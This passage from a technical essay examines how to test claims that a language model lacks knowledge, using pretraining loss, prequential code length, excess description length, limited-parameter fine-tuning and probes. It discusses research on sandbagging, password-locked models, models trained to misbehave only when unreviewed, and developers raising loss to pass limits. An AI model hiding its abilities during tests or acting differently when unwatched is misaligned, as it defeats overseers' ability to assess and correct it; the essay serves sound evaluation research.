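| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The last two rows show the same reversal, on a smaller scale, for Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

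Ivanov's data on 19 open models allow a rough estimate of how fast this gap opens. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version produced by pretraining. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

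*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound. This is an empirical remark about benchmark scores, but it has the same direction as the inequality for K(x|M). A low loss shows that a model can do something, but a high loss doesn't rule out other abilities.

Kaplan's other main objection is that developers could raise the loss without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) shrinks towards the end of pretraining, adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction, training a model that produces text by a different process, and letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Developers could do this without intending to cheat, because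 customers don't pay for low pretraining loss and a company under a limit would have little reason to keep it low. But a company could get a worse score on a broad capability index only by making a worse product or lying about it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

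### High loss without ignorance

This incentive is stronger when a developer wants to show that a model lacks knowledge, for example about pathogens. A high loss on pathogen text then helps the developer, and no customer will complain about it. So a tester has to check the other explanations for a high loss before treating it as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Format is the easiest problem to deal with. A chat assistant is trained on users' questions followed by its own answers, so it may predict a bare textbook page badly. The tester can try the corpus in several formats and keep the lowest total. She can also correct the model's confidence with a temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens all its probabilities. For the overconfident predictor of human choices, a temperature of 4 turns 99% into about 76% and reduces the total from 1,625 bits to about 800. Stating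 the temperature takes about ten bits.

Ivanov gives an extreme example of a distorted score, in which a model never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. The tester can fix this by mixing the model's predictions with a small share, say 0.1%, of a uniform distribution over tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each forbidden token then takes at most 27 bits, and the mixing adds only about 1,400 bits to a corpus of a million tokens. Subtler distortions are harder to fix because the tester has to know what they are. For example, training a model to refuse questions about pathogens may also make it assign low probabilities to accurate text about them, even though the knowledge is still in its weights. Fine-tuning might reverse this, but adjusting the temperature won't.

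Later training can also add knowledge after the measurement. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that laboratories under a limit on pretraining loss might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Similarly, a developer could measure a base model's loss on psychology, publish the result, and then teach the model psychology. The test therefore has to cover the version people will use. It should also cover the base model, since later training may have distorted the final version's predictions. If the base model compresses the domain well and the final version does not, later training probably hid the knowledge.

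A single pass through the corpus also does not measure what a model could work out by reasoning. As overfeed.news reports, OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower the model's perplexity. Suppose a model can derive the right temperature for a laboratory procedure from general chemistry in a thousand tokens of reasoning, but gives that number a low probability when it appears in a text. Its code length for the number will be the same as that of a model that neither knows the temperature nor can derive it. The tester can include this ability by letting the model reason before each scored answer, but the extra compute makes this practical for a few hundred answers and hardly for a whole corpus.

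Loss may still be a good measure of knowledge, despite the evidence from the two companies. Raschka thinks that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply it. If he is right, the three Claude Sonnet models may have had the same loss because they knew about the same amount, and the later ones scored higher because they made better use of what they knew. Loss would then measure their knowledge fairly well but be a poor predictor of their abilities. This is still a problem for a developer whose safety case rests on a high loss, because a model that knows only a little about its overseers can become much better at using that knowledge.

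## Measuring knowledge by how cheaply a model learns the domain

Two models can compress a domain corpus equally badly and still need very different amounts of training before they predict it well. If one needs only a few examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already. A tester can therefore train the model on the domain and count the bits the learning takes, instead of scoring a fixed model. Training also removes some misleading causes of high loss, since a little of it will usually correct a model's overconfidence or adapt it to an unfamiliar page layout.

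### Predict, pay, train, repeat

The usual way to count these bits is prequential ("predictive sequential") coding. The model predicts the next item, the tester records how many bits the item takes under that prediction, and the model trains on the item before predicting the one after it. The method goes back to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the data.

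*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a message. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob what 1,000 people chose. Both know each person's options, but only Alice knows the choices. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on a training algorithm and all its settings. Alice encodes the first choice using her model's prediction, and Bob decodes it using his. Both then train on that choice in the same way, so their copies still match for the second choice. Training usually involves random numbers, so in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), Alice and Bob also agree on a random seed. By the end, Bob has all the choices and the trained model, without Alice having sent him any weights.

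Let oᵢ be the i-th pair of options, yᵢ the choice, and θᵢ₋₁ the weights after training on the first i − 1 choices. The length of the message in bits is

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | oᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

On a graph of the loss on each new choice against the number of choices already seen, L is the area under the curve. (The area above the curve's final level is the quick estimate of epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues use, and excess description length is a close relative.)

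Since Bob can rebuild the data from the message, L is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds that a full count must include the length of the learning algorithm. If training starts from M, the same argument gives an upper bound on K(x|M), the data's complexity given M.

Retraining a network after every item would take far too long, so Blier and Ollivier divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block without a model, at log₂ k bits per item when there are k possible answers. After each block, she and the receiver both train a model on all the data sent so far and use it to encode the next block. Later blocks can be longer because the loss changes more slowly as data accumulates. In *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang, Li and colleagues make each block 1.5 times as long as the one before.

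Blier and Ollivier asked whether large networks compress data at all when the bits needed to describe the network are included. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and encoded the labels for a receiver who already had the images. Without a model, the labels take 199 kilobits. A trained network's weights alone would take more than 8,600 kilobits if sent as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The prequential code took 4.10 kilobits in total, or about 0.07 bits per label, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

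Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, reduced the MNIST figure to about 3.0 kilobits. They kept training one network instead of restarting at each boundary, and replayed earlier examples during training. They tested the network on each new batch, then used the batch to adjust the model's temperature, and only then trained on it. For most computing budgets, this approach gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies prequential coding to a model's internal representations.

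Bornschein and colleagues measured how much a network's code shortens when it knows in advance which input matters. They overlaid three digits in red, green and blue and trained networks to name the red one. Networks that received all three colours ended up about as accurate as networks that received only red, but their codes were about 300 nats (430 bits) longer. The code lengths therefore showed a benefit of prior knowledge that the final accuracy did not clearly show.

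### Two starts on the same data

To measure what a pretrained model knows, the tester runs the procedure on the same corpus with the pretrained model and with an untrained one, then subtracts the pretrained model's total from the untrained model's. Zhang and colleagues derive this difference as an estimate of K(x) − K(x|M), replacing each term with a prequential code length.

In a new example, the people are more predictable than in the earlier one, and we divide their 1,000 choices into five blocks of 200.

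| Block | Blank model, bits per choice | Total bits | Pretrained model, bits per choice | Total bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 180 | 0.62 | 124 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.60 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 140 | 0.60 | 120 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.60 | 120 | 0 |
| All | | 800 | | 624 | 176 |

Both models end at 0.6 bits per choice, which would come to 600 bits for the whole corpus. While learning, the blank model used 200 bits more than that, and the pretrained model used 24 more. The pretrained model therefore needed 176 fewer bits than the blank model, so by this measure it started with 88% of what there was to learn.

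If the tester had scored both models without training them, the blank one would have needed 1,000 bits and the pretrained one 700. On a corpus ten times as long, that 300-bit saving would grow to 3,000 bits, but the head start would still be 176 bits because both models have finished learning. The head start levels off as the corpus grows, as I(x:M) does.

Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on artificial text, where they could control how much there was to learn by changing the number of independent word-pair statistics used to generate it. The measure rose almost in proportion to that number, with a correlation of about 0.98. On images with random labels, it stayed close to zero, even when the network could memorise the labels it had trained on.

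Their results on real language models matter more for claims that a model is ignorant. Four models each scored 33.3%, exactly chance, on a three-way test of how one sentence relates to another. Three of them had head starts of 790 to 2,300 nats over the weakest, BERT-base, and did better than it after training. Zhang and colleagues also trained two of the models on SNLI, a similar dataset. This added 1,440 nats to the head start of BERT-base and 1,610 to that of the larger RoBERTa, so the measured value of the same extra knowledge was similar in two rather different models.

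In another experiment, a network learned four image-classification tasks in turn and afterwards got every image in the first task wrong. Its head start on that task was still 10,400 nats, compared with 11,500 for a network that got 48% right. So the network that got every image wrong still knew a lot about the task.

### The blank model and the corpus

The head start depends heavily on the choice of blank model. If the blank is a network with random weights, most of the head start on a psychology textbook will come from knowing English, as with a weak reference model. Such a network may also never catch up. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, trained a network with BERT's design from scratch on SQuAD, a set of almost 90,000 reading-comprehension questions. It scored 14.9 out of 100, compared with 86.5 for the pretrained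 BERT. If the blank never caught up, the head start would keep growing with the corpus and would no longer measure a fixed amount of knowledge. A twin trained without the domain's documents is a better blank, provided the filtering left it ignorant of the domain.

The blank model can also start too slowly. Blier and Ollivier found that one large network beat uniform guessing on new images after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for the bits wasted by overfitting at the start. If the blank model has this problem, the comparison overstates the pretrained model's knowledge.

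A model can also get a head start from familiarity with the task format. Yogatama and colleagues compared BERT with a copy that had already been trained on other language tasks, including question answering. After training on SQuAD, BERT scored 86.5 and the copy 87.1, but the code took 102.4 kilobits with BERT and 31.7 with the copy. Yogatama and colleagues say a major reason for the difference was that the copy already had a trained output layer and could predict the first block of data, whereas for BERT they had to encode that block without a model. Much of the gap may therefore reflect familiarity with the kind of task. A control corpus in the same format but on another subject would help to separate this familiarity from knowledge of the subject, as the geology text did for compression.

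Encoding the first block without a model can also hide knowledge. In the example, the block would take 200 bits instead of the 140 it takes with the pretrained model, and the head start would drop from 176 bits to 116. To detect knowledge, a tester should let the model predict from the first item whenever its output layer allows it.

A short corpus understates the head start because it ends before the blank model has caught up. If the tester had stopped after 200 choices, the head start would have been only 60 bits. Encoding in blocks makes both codes too long because the model can't improve within a block. If the losses in the table fall steadily between boundaries, encoding one choice at a time would take about 760 and 614 bits, for a head start of 146 bits. The order of the data also affects the result, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging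 over several orders.

### When a knowledgeable model looks ignorant

Badly chosen training settings are the biggest danger in a test of whether a model is ignorant of a domain, because training can erase the knowledge the test is meant to detect. Suppose the tester picks a learning rate that suits the blank model but is too high for the pretrained one. The first round of training then overwrites much of what the pretrained model knew, and its losses run 0.70, 0.95, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.62. The total is 768 bits, which gives a head start of only 32 bits, less than the 60 the model saved on the first block alone. A careful tester would notice the jump in loss after the first block. But if the model had hidden its knowledge at first, so that its loss began at 1.0, the results would look much like those of a model without that knowledge.

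Effects of this size are realistic. Bornschein and colleagues added three refinements, including better calibration, to one network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The code length fell from 32,400 nats to 23,300. If a poor run lengthened the pretrained model's code in the example by the same proportion, it would grow from 624 bits to 868. The blank model's code is only 800 bits, so the pretrained model's measured knowledge would be negative.

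Pretraining may make a model harder to train. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, Bornschein and colleagues found that retraining from scratch beat continued training when the most compute was used. They suspect that training on some data makes a network learn less well from more. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper attributes this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change. A test based on how easily a model learns could therefore rank the version with more pretraining as knowing less.

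The best protection is to try many training recipes on the pretrained model and keep the shortest code. As with the choice of prompt, this adds little to the message, since naming one of 64 recipes takes only six bits. Blier and Ollivier also switched between models during a run, which shortened their codes even when the models were copies of one network whose training had stopped at different times. A developer who wants to show that a model knows little about the domain has little reason to make this effort, and could shrink the head start by tuning only the blank model. The tester should therefore give both models the same tuning budget and let critics submit recipes for the pretrained one.

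Even with good tuning, the head start is a difference between two upper bounds, so it has the same weakness as the saving from a single pass.

### Recent evidence on the estimator

The area above the final loss is supposed to measure how many bits a pattern takes to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) tested this by using it to predict which patterns networks would learn. The networks were trained to classify whether a handwritten digit was 5 or above. In one setup, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable hint, while its shape was harder to learn but more reliable. Marty and colleagues estimated the bits needed to learn each feature from separate training runs in which only that feature was informative, then added the bits needed to encode the labels with it. Networks should rely on colour while data is scarce and switch to shape when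 the total for shape becomes smaller. Across setups that varied the features' reliability and complexity, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This is good evidence that the area reflects real difficulty for the learner, at least for small networks and simple images. Each point on the curve required training a new network until it stopped improving, which would have taken too much compute for anything larger. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes learning easier because the model has already absorbed some of the structure. The two-start comparison relies on this, but their experiments didn't test it.

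Their result also suggests that, on a small corpus, the blank model may learn only a shortcut, such as the rule that people usually take the sure option, and its loss may level off well above where it would settle with more data. A tester who mistook that plateau for the final loss would underestimate how much there was to learn, and so overestimate the share that the pretrained model already knew.

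Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, examine a related quantity, the prequential code length minus the final network's code length on the same training data. Blier and Ollivier had interpreted this difference, without proof, as the information the weights contain about the data. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average over training runs, the difference is at least the number of bits the labels contributed to the trained weights. The proof assumes that the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, but that its weights don't reveal exactly which labels it trained on.

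In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. On CIFAR-100, the difference was negative for three of 99 networks, which is impossible for a description length. The theorem didn't apply to those three because they had barely learned their training data.

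To claim that a model is ignorant of a domain, a tester needs an upper bound of this kind. But this one requires a record of the training run, which an outside tester with only the finished weights doesn't have, and it holds for the average run rather than for a particular model. Yang and colleagues have not tested it on language models, and they name large-scale pretraining as a case where the assumption of a near-perfect fit is harder to meet. The theorem also covers only a single training run, so it doesn't bound the head start, which compares two runs.

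## Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

Suppose two models predict records of human choices no better than a coin toss, at 1 bit per choice, and a tester trains both on the records. The blank model from the earlier example needs 800 choices before its loss falls to 0.6 bits. The other, which we can call the locked model, needs only ten. Ten two-way choices carry at most about ten bits, probably far too few to describe how people choose, so the locked model must have had most of that knowledge from the start. Training the locked model is elicitation because it brings out an ability the model already has, while training the blank model is teaching.

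The difference between the locked and blank models matters for a claim that a model is ignorant, because anyone with ten examples could unlock the locked one. If both models train after every choice, the locked model encodes the 1,000 choices in 604 bits and the blank model in about 760, so the head start distinguishes them. But a head start depends on which blank model is chosen, whereas the measures below need only the model under test.

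### The cost of learning

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the prequential code length keeps growing with the corpus as long as the answers stay partly unpredictable. Their surplus description length (SDL) counts only the bits above the unavoidable minimum. Let Lᵢ be the expected loss on the i-th item before the model trains on it, and let H be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Then

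SDL = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − H),

where the sum runs over an endless supply of items. Nobody knows H for human choices, so Whitney and colleagues also define a version in which the tester picks a target loss ε:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

With a target of 0.65 bits per choice, the blank model's first four blocks contribute 70, 50, 30 and 10 bits, so its SDL is 160 bits. The pretrained model's SDL is 10 bits. If the corpus had ended after 400 choices, the blank model would not have reached the target, and the tester could report only that its SDL was at least 120 bits. If the target is below H, the SDL is infinite.

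Whitney and colleagues found that a short test can rank candidates wrongly. They trained small networks to recognise MNIST digits from three kinds of input: raw pixels, the output of a network trained on photographs, and the output of a network trained to compress the digits. With 60 labelled images, the compressed digits gave the lowest loss and the shortest code. With about 32,000, they gave the highest loss of the three. The photograph network's output reached the target loss of 0.1 nats after 3,395 images, with a surplus of 261 nats, but the compressed digits still had not reached it at about 32,000. A tester using SDL would have seen at 60 images that the ranking could change, because all three figures were still lower bounds. In a test of ignorance, a fast early gain may also come from a shortcut that never leads to good predictions.

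Donoway and colleagues replace the unknown minimum with the loss that the trained model actually reaches. Their excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = L − n · ℓ,

where L is the prequential code length of the n training items and ℓ is the final model's average loss on new items from the same source. In the running example, EDL is the 200 bits that the blank model used beyond the 600 that its final loss accounts for, and the 24 that the pretrained model used. These are the bits that training moved from the records into each model in a form that helps with new people.

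EDL makes sense only alongside the losses before and after training.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | EDL, training after every 200 choices | EDL, training after every choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.0 | 0.6 | 200 | 160 |
| Pretrained | 0.7 | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |
| Locked | 1.0 | 0.6 | 80 | 4 |
| Blank, training fails | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The pretrained model has a low EDL because it showed most of its knowledge before training. The locked model has a low EDL despite a large gain, which indicates hidden knowledge. The model in the last row has an EDL of zero because it learned nothing. A low EDL alone therefore can't distinguish these three models.

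### What the figure depends on

The locked model's EDL rises from 4 bits to 80 when the tester trains it less often, because it has to encode the whole first block before it can learn anything. Donoway and colleagues prove that different training algorithms can give different EDLs for the same model and data. They regard this as a real feature of learning, since some procedures extract information more efficiently. Extra passes through the data can also raise EDL, because they can lower the final loss without adding to L (the receiver already has the labels). If further passes brought the blank model down to 0.55 bits per choice, its EDL would rise from 200 to 250. A comparison between models must therefore use the same algorithm, batch size and stopping rule for each.

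EDL can also be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least zero if no training step raises the expected loss on new data and the training and test items are independent draws from the same source. Expected EDL is the sum, over all the items, of the model's expected loss when it reaches each item minus its final expected loss. If the expected loss never rises, none of these differences is negative. Too high a learning rate can make it rise, and so can training until the model memorises its data. If the pretrained model's losses rose block by block from 0.70 to 0.90 bits, L would be 800 bits and n · ℓ would be 900, for an EDL of −100.

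A positive EDL doesn't guarantee that training went well. In the earlier example, where the learning rate overwrote the pretrained model's knowledge, the code took 768 bits. If that run also ended at 0.6 bits per choice, its EDL is 168 bits instead of 24, and the pretrained model appears to have almost as little knowledge as the blank one.

Chance also affects the result of a single run. A two-way prediction that averages 0.6 bits per choice is right about 85% of the time, and takes 0.23 bits when right and 2.78 when wrong. Over 1,000 choices, the total typically varies by about 28 bits from one sample of people to another. The blank model's 200 bits are well above this variation, but the pretrained model's 24 bits are within it. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation between runs, which matters most when the corpus is small.

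### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, most of which bear on claims that a model lacks knowledge. In the simplest, coin tosses decide the answers. A well-calibrated model needs 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 of these answers, and the trained model would need 1,000 bits for another 1,000, so EDL is zero. A tester can check the measurement by shuffling the answers in a real corpus and repeating the run. If EDL stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement.

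Another example shows why elicitation can take so few bits. Suppose a model has eight rules for predicting choices and treats them as equally likely. Seven rules predict that a certain person will take the sure $50, and one predicts the coin toss. The person takes the coin toss. The model gave that choice a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits, and the choice shows which rule applies. If that rule then saves 0.4 bits per choice, it saves 400 bits over the next 1,000 choices.

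Donoway and colleagues conclude from examples like this that a label with two possible values can supply many bits about the underlying rule. This is true only of surprising answers. Before the person chose, the expected information was only 0.54 bits, because the likely answer would have eliminated just one rule. A two-way answer supplies at most one bit on average, so picking one rule out of 1,000 takes about ten answers even when every question splits the remaining rules evenly, which is still very few compared with what it would take to teach the rule.

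Rare cases have the opposite effect and can hide knowledge. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the items lowers the average loss by only πΔ. Suppose one record in 1,000 involves a threat, and a model knows enough about how people respond to threats to save a full bit on each such record. In a corpus of 1,000 records, this knowledge saves about one bit in total, which is far below the noise. Yet it could be the most important thing the model knows about manipulation. A tester should therefore build a separate corpus from the cases that matter for the harm.

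Learning the answer format can look like hidden knowledge. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over eight possible replies, although only "A" and "B" count as answers. Its loss is 3 bits per choice. After a few examples it gives only those two replies, and its loss falls to 1 bit. The gain is large and the EDL is small, just as for the locked model, but the model still predicts people's choices no better than a coin toss. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. The tester could also rescale the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1, and the loss would then be 1 bit both before and after training.

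### Rising and falling curves

A tester can also repeat the measurement with different amounts of data and divide each EDL by the number of items. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per item to fall steadily during elicitation as the amount of data grows, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. During teaching it may rise at first, because the model has to learn several pieces of knowledge before they help much with new items.

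The running example shows both patterns if the models train after every choice. For the locked model, EDL per choice is 0.4 bits after 10 choices, 0.04 after 100 and 0.004 after 1,000. For the blank model, it is 0.05 bits after 200 choices, 0.10 after 400 and 0.20 after 800. It then falls to 0.16 after 1,000 choices because the model has stopped learning.

Donoway and colleagues derive the rise and fall from a model in which a task has K separate concepts, each item involves one of them at random, and a single item is enough to learn a concept. Knowing a concept saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n items,

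EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

EDL per item peaks at about 0.3Δ when n is around 1.8K. With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, it is about 0.05 bits after 10 items, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. A tester who started measuring at 1,000 items would see only the decline and could mistake teaching for elicitation, so measurements have to start with very small samples.

They also preview experiments from a companion paper on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell steadily when the models already had the ability and rose at first when they did not. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero. In the most informative experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how it learned a related task. This prior training changed the related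 task from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the first skill themselves, they knew what the model had learned, so the change in EDL must come largely from prior knowledge.

*Bits That Count* (2026), which appears to be that companion paper, reports similar patterns for reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. Elicitation reached comparable performance with orders of magnitude less information than teaching. These results support the distinction for skills that researchers can clearly teach or withhold. Knowledge of human psychology is more likely to be partial, and a model that knows half of a domain would need both elicitation and teaching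 in the same run.

### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit how much training can teach a model is to limit how many of its parameters may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models can be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, while recovering 95% required training thousands to tens of thousands. Across tasks, model sizes and model families, the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

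At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, and choosing them at random adds almost nothing to the message's length. Anything else the improved model needed for the task was therefore already in its other weights. This reasoning is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 parameters could hold 320,000 bits, enough for a lot of new knowledge. Format may also explain some of the gap.

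Donoway and colleagues found limits far below that ceiling. Training a small set of parameters began to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning when EDL passed 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, or about 1 bit for teaching. For 10,000 parameters, that is 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and about 10,000 for teaching. They have no theory explaining these values, so a tester could not assume they hold for a new model.

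*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same restriction to look for behaviours that a model can produce but rarely shows. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to misbehave only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. One version ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish five such models from well-behaved controls. They then trained a random 5% of the adjustable parameters on 450 examples of each behaviour without the triggering instructions. Every model with a hidden behaviour picked it up more strongly than its control.

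The fraction of parameters made a large difference, because no model learned anything with too few and the controls also learned the behaviour with too many. When Kane and colleagues compared the five models with one another at 5%, four readily learned their own hidden behaviour. The fifth already had a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished but learned it only with difficulty, so a tester who tried only that setting would have missed the habit.

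They also found a clear case in which slow learning did not mean missing knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 model tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of its parameters was enough to bring out this behaviour almost fully. Training it to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. Gemma can write Greek, but it doesn't tend to when asked a question in English. The method measures how close a behaviour is to what the model already tends to do, and a model may know a subject well without tending to display it.

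Elizabeth Donoway is the first author of the EDL theory paper and the 2025 parameter study, and a co-author of the work on hidden behaviours, so agreement between these papers is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Searching for abilities that are known to be there

Researchers can study how often a search misses an ability by training password-locked models, which do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They can confirm that the ability is there by entering the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was somewhat less reliable.

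*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find models that sandbag, or hide what they can do during a test, when another team was trying to confuse them. That team prepared five models from the same 70-billion-parameter original, password-locking two and giving the other three odd habits as decoys. The investigators had 160 person-hours to find the locked models by prompting them, reading transcripts and inspecting their internals. They classified one of the five correctly, because they missed one locked model and wrongly flagged the three unlocked ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

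Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored the full performance of every locked model. The investigators did badly partly because training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

Those false alarms matter less when testing a claim that a model lacks knowledge. If a harmless model improves sharply after one demonstration, it probably already had an ability that the original test missed, even though nobody hid it on purpose. Training is therefore a better test of whether a model has knowledge than of whether it is concealing it.

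However, the results depended heavily on the kind of demonstration. Training a model on demonstrations of tasks where it was not underperforming did not improve its performance on the tasks where it was. Training it not to refuse also failed. The 2024 study had more success with demonstrations from a restricted domain, but no team had designed its models to defeat the search. A tester who trains a model on general psychology could miss a hidden ability to predict its overseers.

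### What a low or a high figure can support

A low EDL with a large gain is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Like Bob, anyone with the original model, the questions and the training program can rebuild the trained model from the encoded answers, so the trained model contains at most L bits, plus a constant, from any other source. For the locked model after ten choices, L is 10 bits. If the trained model then predicts people as well as a law of 3,000 bits would, nearly all of the law came from the original model, the questions or the program. As a control, we can train the blank model on the same ten choices with the same program. If it learns nothing, the law probably came from the original locked model.

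This bound uses the whole message L, including the unpredictable part of the answers, which EDL leaves out. A gain after ten examples is therefore much better evidence than the same gain after 1,000, even if the EDL is equally low. The argument also assumes that the law can't be described much more briefly. Nobody can prove this for a long law, so in practice the evidence for it is the blank model's slow progress.

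No similar argument shows that a high EDL means knowledge is missing. The learning rate may have erased the knowledge, or the demonstrations may have come from the wrong task. The model with the encrypted textbook would seem to need the whole book taught from scratch, because ordinary training has no practical way to find the key. A high EDL shows only how much information one procedure needed. If a developer tries 64 procedures and the lowest EDL is 180 bits, then learning the domain takes at most about 180 bits, and a better procedure may reduce this to 4.

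A developer could estimate how often the search succeeds by teaching the domain to 20 copies of the model, locking each copy in a different way, and having a separate team run the search without knowing which copies are locked. If the search finds the knowledge in all 20, and the copies are a fair sample of the ways knowledge might be hidden, the search could still miss up to about 14% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. With even starting odds and no false alarms, as in the earlier calculation, a failed search would lower the probability that the real model has the knowledge to at most about 12%.

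The assumption of a fair sample is hard to defend. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Kane and colleagues do not estimate how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or wrongly reports one. For now, a developer could use the 12% figure only for knowledge hidden in ways similar to those used in the 20 copies.

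## Looking for the domain in a model's internal representations

Training a model on the domain can destroy the knowledge that the tester is looking for. She can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and examine its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model has a series of layers, each of which produces thousands of activations for every token. The tester runs the model on a few thousand short stories and records the activations at one layer and one position in each. She labels each story for the property of interest, such as whether a character holds a false belief. She then trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and scores it on new stories. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

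A probe may score well even if the model doesn't represent the property, because the probe may learn the task by itself during training.

### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. To see how much a probe learns by itself, they invented tasks that only the probe could learn. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and counted that tag as correct wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. ELMo, the early language model they tested, could not contain these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them.

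A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe did almost as well on labels that had nothing to do with ELMo's training. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and it can rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

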